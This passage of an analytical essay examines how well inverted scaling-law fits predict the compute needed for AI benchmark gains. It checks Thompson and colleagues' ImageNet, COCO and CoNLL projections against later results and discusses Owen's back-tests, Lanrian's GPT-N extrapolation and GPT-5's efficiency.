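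Reinforcement learning has still been a bargain because it started so small. If it uses a fraction q of the pretraining compute and a developer scales it up m times, total training compute rises by a factor of

(1 + q × m) / (1 + q).

At q = 0.01, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. At q = 1, the level that xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two from cheap scaling before this limit. A month earlier, in his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had expected only one.

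More efficient training methods could change these slopes, as they can for pretraining, and Ord's charts can't rule that out. The charts may also understate the value of reinforcement learning because, by his own account, it lets models make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer in one example.

Longer answers avoid a large training bill, but the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 100 times the compute costs a dollar. Answering a million questions this way would cost an extra $990,000, far less than a larger training run. For 100 billion questions, the extra cost would be $99 billion, more than the $78 billion estimated for scaling up Amodei's run by a factor of 78.

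## Testing projections against what happened

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) contains one of the few inverted scaling fits old enough to compare with later results. The researchers drew on 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. They concluded that progress along current lines was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

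The most data came from ImageNet, a test in which a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Across 51 models, the slope of log error against log compute was −0.11, so b = 0.11. If performance is defined as 1 divided by the error rate, the compute required grows as about the ninth power of performance (1/0.11), with a 95% interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore takes 2^9, or about 500, times the compute, with a range from about 130 to 15,000.

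For comparison, Thompson and colleagues argue from statistical theory that the power can't be below four. Halving a statistical error takes at least four times the data. If the network must also have more parameters than data points, it needs at least four times the parameters too. Training compute grows as the product of data and parameters, so it rises at least 16-fold.

Compute explained 43% of the variation in log error. Adding the release year to the fit left the slope at −0.11 and implied that three years of better methods reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

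But this regression uses the operations in one pass through the network, not total training compute, because few papers reported enough to work out the total. Larger models often make more passes during training as well, so total compute grows faster than compute per pass. If the number of passes grew as the square root of the operations per pass, a ninth power for compute per pass would become a 13.5th power for total compute.

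### The fit behind the targets

The paper uses two kinds of curve to project the compute needed for two ImageNet targets. Its "polynomial" fit is a power law. In its exponential fit, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1 divided by the error, so the required compute grows exponentially with performance. The table converts the paper's figures to FLOP.

| ImageNet error | Power law | Exponential fit |
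|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 5% | 10^28 | 10^36 |
| 1% | 10^37 | 10^129 |

Reaching 5% error would take 10^5 times more compute according to the power law and 10^13 times more according to the exponential fit. Yet the two curves fit the data about equally well, with the power law explaining 45% of the variation in log error and the exponential explaining 48% of the variation in inverse error.

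The ninth power can't produce the numbers in the table. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a gain factor of 2.3, and 2.3^9 is only about 1,800. For the 1% target, the ninth power gives a few billion times the compute, but the table lists 10^14 times.

The paper has a second ImageNet regression, based on "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and running time. Its slope is about −0.07, so compute grows as roughly the 14th power of performance. This regression reproduces the table. With its intercept of 0.10 and a slope of −0.074, which rounds to the published one, the three error rates correspond to 10^14, 10^19 and 10^28 gigaflops, exactly as printed. (One gigaflop here is a billion operations.)

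The headline projection comes from the weaker of the two regressions, which had only 13 models. With a slope of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.02, the 95% range for reaching 5% is about 2,000 to 550 billion times the compute. The ninth power in the text and the 10^5 in the table describe different measures of compute, but a reader who took both figures would not realise this.

### The same benchmarks two years later

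In July 2022, Thompson and colleagues published a revision covering 1,527 papers. It works as a partial retest because it lists newer records and fits new lines to more data. By then, a model called CoCa had reduced the best ImageNet error to 9.0%.

The next table compares the two versions for ImageNet and two other benchmarks. COCO tests whether a model can find and label objects in photographs, and its error here is 100% minus the average precision of the boxes the model draws. CoNLL 2003 tests whether a model can pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text. The projected multipliers are calculated from the slopes implied by the 2020 tables. The last two columns give compute in FLOP, taken from the fitted lines rather than measured for the record-setting models.

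| Benchmark | Best error, 2020 | Best error, 2022 | Projected extra compute | Old error, 2020 line | New error, 2022 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 27 times | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| COCO | 46.7% | 36.7% | 50,000 times | 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 60,000 times | 10^22 | 10^23 |

Differences of up to about tenfold between the last two columns mean little, because the two versions may count compute differently. For example, the revision explicitly adds up pretraining, training and fine-tuning, which should make its figures higher if anything.

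The COCO projection clearly failed. Multiplying 10^23 FLOP by 50,000 gives 5 × 10^27, ten times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run on public record. The model that reached 36.7% in 2022, DINO, can't have used anything like that. (The revision's own projections start from a COCO error of 38.7%, which doesn't match its list of records, but the earlier line would require thousands of times more compute even for that.)

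The first estimate was too high mainly because the fitted slope was close to zero. The 2020 fit for COCO used 33 models, explained 29% of the variation and had a slope of about 0.02, so the required compute grew as roughly the 50th power of performance. The revision's fit uses 20 models, explains 81% of the variation and gives a power of 16 (interval 13 to 21). At the 16th power, reducing error from 46.7% to 36.7% takes about 50 times the compute instead of 50,000 times. Hardware burden is also a noisy measure, and noise in compute flattens a fitted line, which would have pushed the first estimate up.

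The projection for CoNLL failed in a similar way. The revised power is 37, with an interval from 20 to 200, and Thompson and colleagues call that result preliminary.

The ImageNet projection was much more accurate. The 2020 fitted line required 27 times the compute for an error of 9.0%. The revised hardware fit has a power of 10.8, which lowers this to 14 times, and two years of better methods would cut it by a further factor of 4.6 at the paper's own rate of improvement. That leaves about three times the compute, which is compatible with the two fitted lines given how roughly they measure compute. The individual runs described in the papers also suggest modest growth. NoisyStudent, the record holder in the first version, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips. The revision's newer example, Meta Pseudo Labels, trained for 11 days on 2,048 TPU cores, which is about twice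 as much hardware time because each chip has two cores.

The exponential fit did worse. It implied that reaching a 9.0% error would take about 600 times the compute, and it explains less of the variation in the revised ImageNet data than the power law does (62% compared with 71%). The two curves fit the original data almost equally well, but two years of results favoured the power law.

Results on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, don't clearly confirm or refute the projections. The first version projected a partial-credit score and the revision projects exact matches, so their targets aren't comparable. The lowest exact-match error fell only from 10.1% to 9.4%. Models were already well ahead of people, whose answers exactly match the reference 82% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may come from questions with several reasonable answers, and extra compute wouldn't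 remove those errors.

By mid-2022, no model had reached the first target on ImageNet (5%) or COCO (30%). The projected compute for 5% on ImageNet had nonetheless fallen from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP, and the projected cost from about $100 billion to $1 billion. The revision gives the remaining increase in compute as a factor of 567. This figure again comes from the hardware fit, since (9/5)^10.8 is about 570. The revision's main regression has a power of 12.1, which would give about 1,200.

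### What "along current lines" protects

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to reach their targets by spending that much. They wrote that the costs would be prohibitive and that enormous effort was going into better methods. They used the projections to show how much efficiency would have to improve.

A projection that assumes unchanged methods isn't proved wrong when methods improve, and the ImageNet result is consistent with this defence. The defence is weaker for COCO. The COCO regression had no term for release date, and its models came from several years, so its line already included some of the usual improvement in methods. Later models should therefore have fallen near the line, unless methods suddenly improved much faster.

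The prediction about cost has held up less well. The revised estimate for 5% on ImageNet, 10^26 FLOP, is a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Developers were willing to use that much compute for language models, which promised far more revenue than a slightly better image classifier. A compute multiplier can help estimate the cost of a performance gain, but not who would pay it or for what application.

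A commenter on the forum post *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* also criticized the first version's method, saying it ignored earlier scaling research. The revision responds at length, arguing that a line fitted to results from across the field is a better guide than experiments with one family of models.

In NASNet, a family of image classifiers, compute per pass grows as only the 5.3rd power of performance. At that rate, halving the error would take about 40 times the compute, compared with about 4,700 times at the power of 12.2 for the field as a whole. If the trend continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. No NASNet has achieved this, so Thompson and colleagues suspect that the family's performance appears to rise quickly with compute because small NASNets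 are unusually bad, rather than because large ones are unusually good. EfficientNet, a family with close to the best results at nearly every size, has a power of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

This is a reason to be cautious about slopes from controlled families, which are otherwise more trustworthy. The evidence is inconclusive, since a NASNet that large may be missing only because nobody trained one. An analyst can check for the problem by comparing the family's smallest models with the best models of the same size from other developers.

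The revision's regression leaves out the year, a weakness for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of release dates. Adding the year raises the power from 12.1 to 15.5, so halving the error with fixed methods takes about 46,000 times the compute instead of 4,400. The revision's projections do not include this correction.

### A small error in the score, a large error in compute

The failed projections look much less wrong when the same lines are used to predict error from compute. An analyst in 2020 who assumed no increase in compute would have predicted 2022 errors of 11.5% on ImageNet and 46.7% on COCO. The actual errors were 9.0% and 36.7%, so the predictions would have missed by 2.5 and 10 percentage points. When the lines were used to estimate the compute needed, the estimates were off by factors of 27 and 50,000.

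To convert one into the other, divide by the slope:

error in tenfold steps of compute ≈ error in points / points gained per tenfold step.

In the 2020 COCO fit, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 2.3 points, so a projection that misses by 10 points is off by a factor of more than 10,000 in compute.

The best systematic test of forward predictions is David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. He converted that loss to "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach it with the best split between parameters and tokens. He then fitted an S-curve relating scaled compute to benchmark scores. In the back-tests, he held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the held-out scores.

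The curve's predictions of overall scores after a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and errors were larger for predictions further ahead. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict: over half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones. The curve also had to be fitted to models that had already made some progress, because scores from weak models contain little information about when scores will start to rise steeply.

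Six points is a good result for a forward prediction. As an example of what it means backwards, take the log-odds slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. Suppose a forecast says that a run of 10^26 FLOP will score 90%, and the finished model scores 84%. The log-odds of 90% are 2.197 and those of 84% are 1.658, so the shortfall is 0.539. Then

0.539 / 0.79 = 0.68 tenfold steps

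M = 10^0.68 ≈ 4.8.

The developer needs 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the target, almost five times the budget. If the model had scored 96%, also a 6-point miss, the developer could have reached 90% with about a seventeenth of the compute.

The cost of the same shortfall depends on the target.

| Target | Actual score | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 74% | 2.7 times |
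| 90% | 84% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 89% | 12 times |
| 98% | 92% | 68 times |

The misses near the top may be smaller than six points, because scores there have less room to vary. But the curve is so flat there that closing even a 2-point shortfall from 98% would take about eight times the compute. The same applies near the bottom of an S-curve, where a large increase in compute barely changes the score.

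A low average error in points doesn't validate a compute multiplier, so a back-test of an inverse projection has to measure error in compute. It leaves the largest models out of the fit, uses the curve to estimate how much compute their scores required, and divides that estimate by the compute they actually used. For the steep middle of a benchmark, Owen's 6-point error suggests a typical compute error of about twofold when extrapolating to ten times more compute. No such estimate applies to a 50,000-fold increase.

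Owen's inverse projection was that 80% on BIG-Bench would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, and he put the chance of getting there by 5 × 10^26 FLOP at about 90%. The second figure is about eight times the first, a reasonable allowance for a target not far beyond the data. A fair test has to use the same tasks and the same measure of scaled compute, which is lower than actual training compute for a model with a poor split between parameters and data.

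### A better model from a smaller run

A longer projection of the same kind depends heavily on which compute one counts. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 post, the forum user Lanrian started from the benchmark scores of the eight model sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, related the scores to loss, and then used a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the compute needed. Lanrian concluded that near-optimal scores across the benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times more compute, and would more likely than not be within reach with 100,000 to 1 million times more. Taking the law's constants from a different part of the Kaplan paper raised the compute estimates two- to fivefold.

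The largest publicly known training run has used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of a little over three tenfold steps. Lanrian also expected that new architectures or training methods might save one or two further tenfold steps within five years. If the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the saving over five years was about 180-fold. Multiplying the two gives an increase in effective compute of about 290,000 times, or 5.5 tenfold steps. By this count, developers had entered the post's likelier range by 2025. Counting only training compute would put them nearly two steps short of it.

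GPT-5 is a clearer case, because Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training compute than the less capable GPT-4.5. In the formula g = M^b, the gain factor g is then above 1 and the compute multiplier M is below 1, so the exponent b would have to be negative. That would mean extra compute makes models worse, which nobody believes. Instead, the constant k, which the inversion assumes is the same for both models, must have risen.

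On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the approach behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. By a rough estimate from how capability rises with compute within the Llama families, closing that gap with fixed methods would take at least 190 times GPT-4's compute. That is 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute. If it equalled Grok 4's, which is probably a generous assumption, it was about 24 times GPT-4's. At the same slopes, that much compute accounts for 0.38 to 0.64 units, or between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the rest came from something other than the size of the run.

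A projection that includes release dates does much better. GPT-5 appeared about 2.4 years after GPT-4, so at the same paper's rate of about 0.4 units a year, better methods alone would have added nearly 1 unit. Closing the remaining gap would take no more than about twice GPT-4's compute. The yearly rate and the two models' scores come from the same data, so this isn't an independent prediction, but it explains how a smaller run could produce a better model.

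Some of the gain counted as better methods in the yearly rate comes from other uses of compute, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted as well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the claim that better models take more compute in total, but it is strong evidence against basing a projection on the final training run, or its pretraining stage, alone.

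In early 2025, inverting any of the scaling exponents in this field would have implied that improving on GPT-4.5 required more compute than GPT-4.5 had used. That would have been right for a developer who repeated GPT-4.5's recipe at a larger scale, but OpenAI changed the recipe, which the projection didn't account for.
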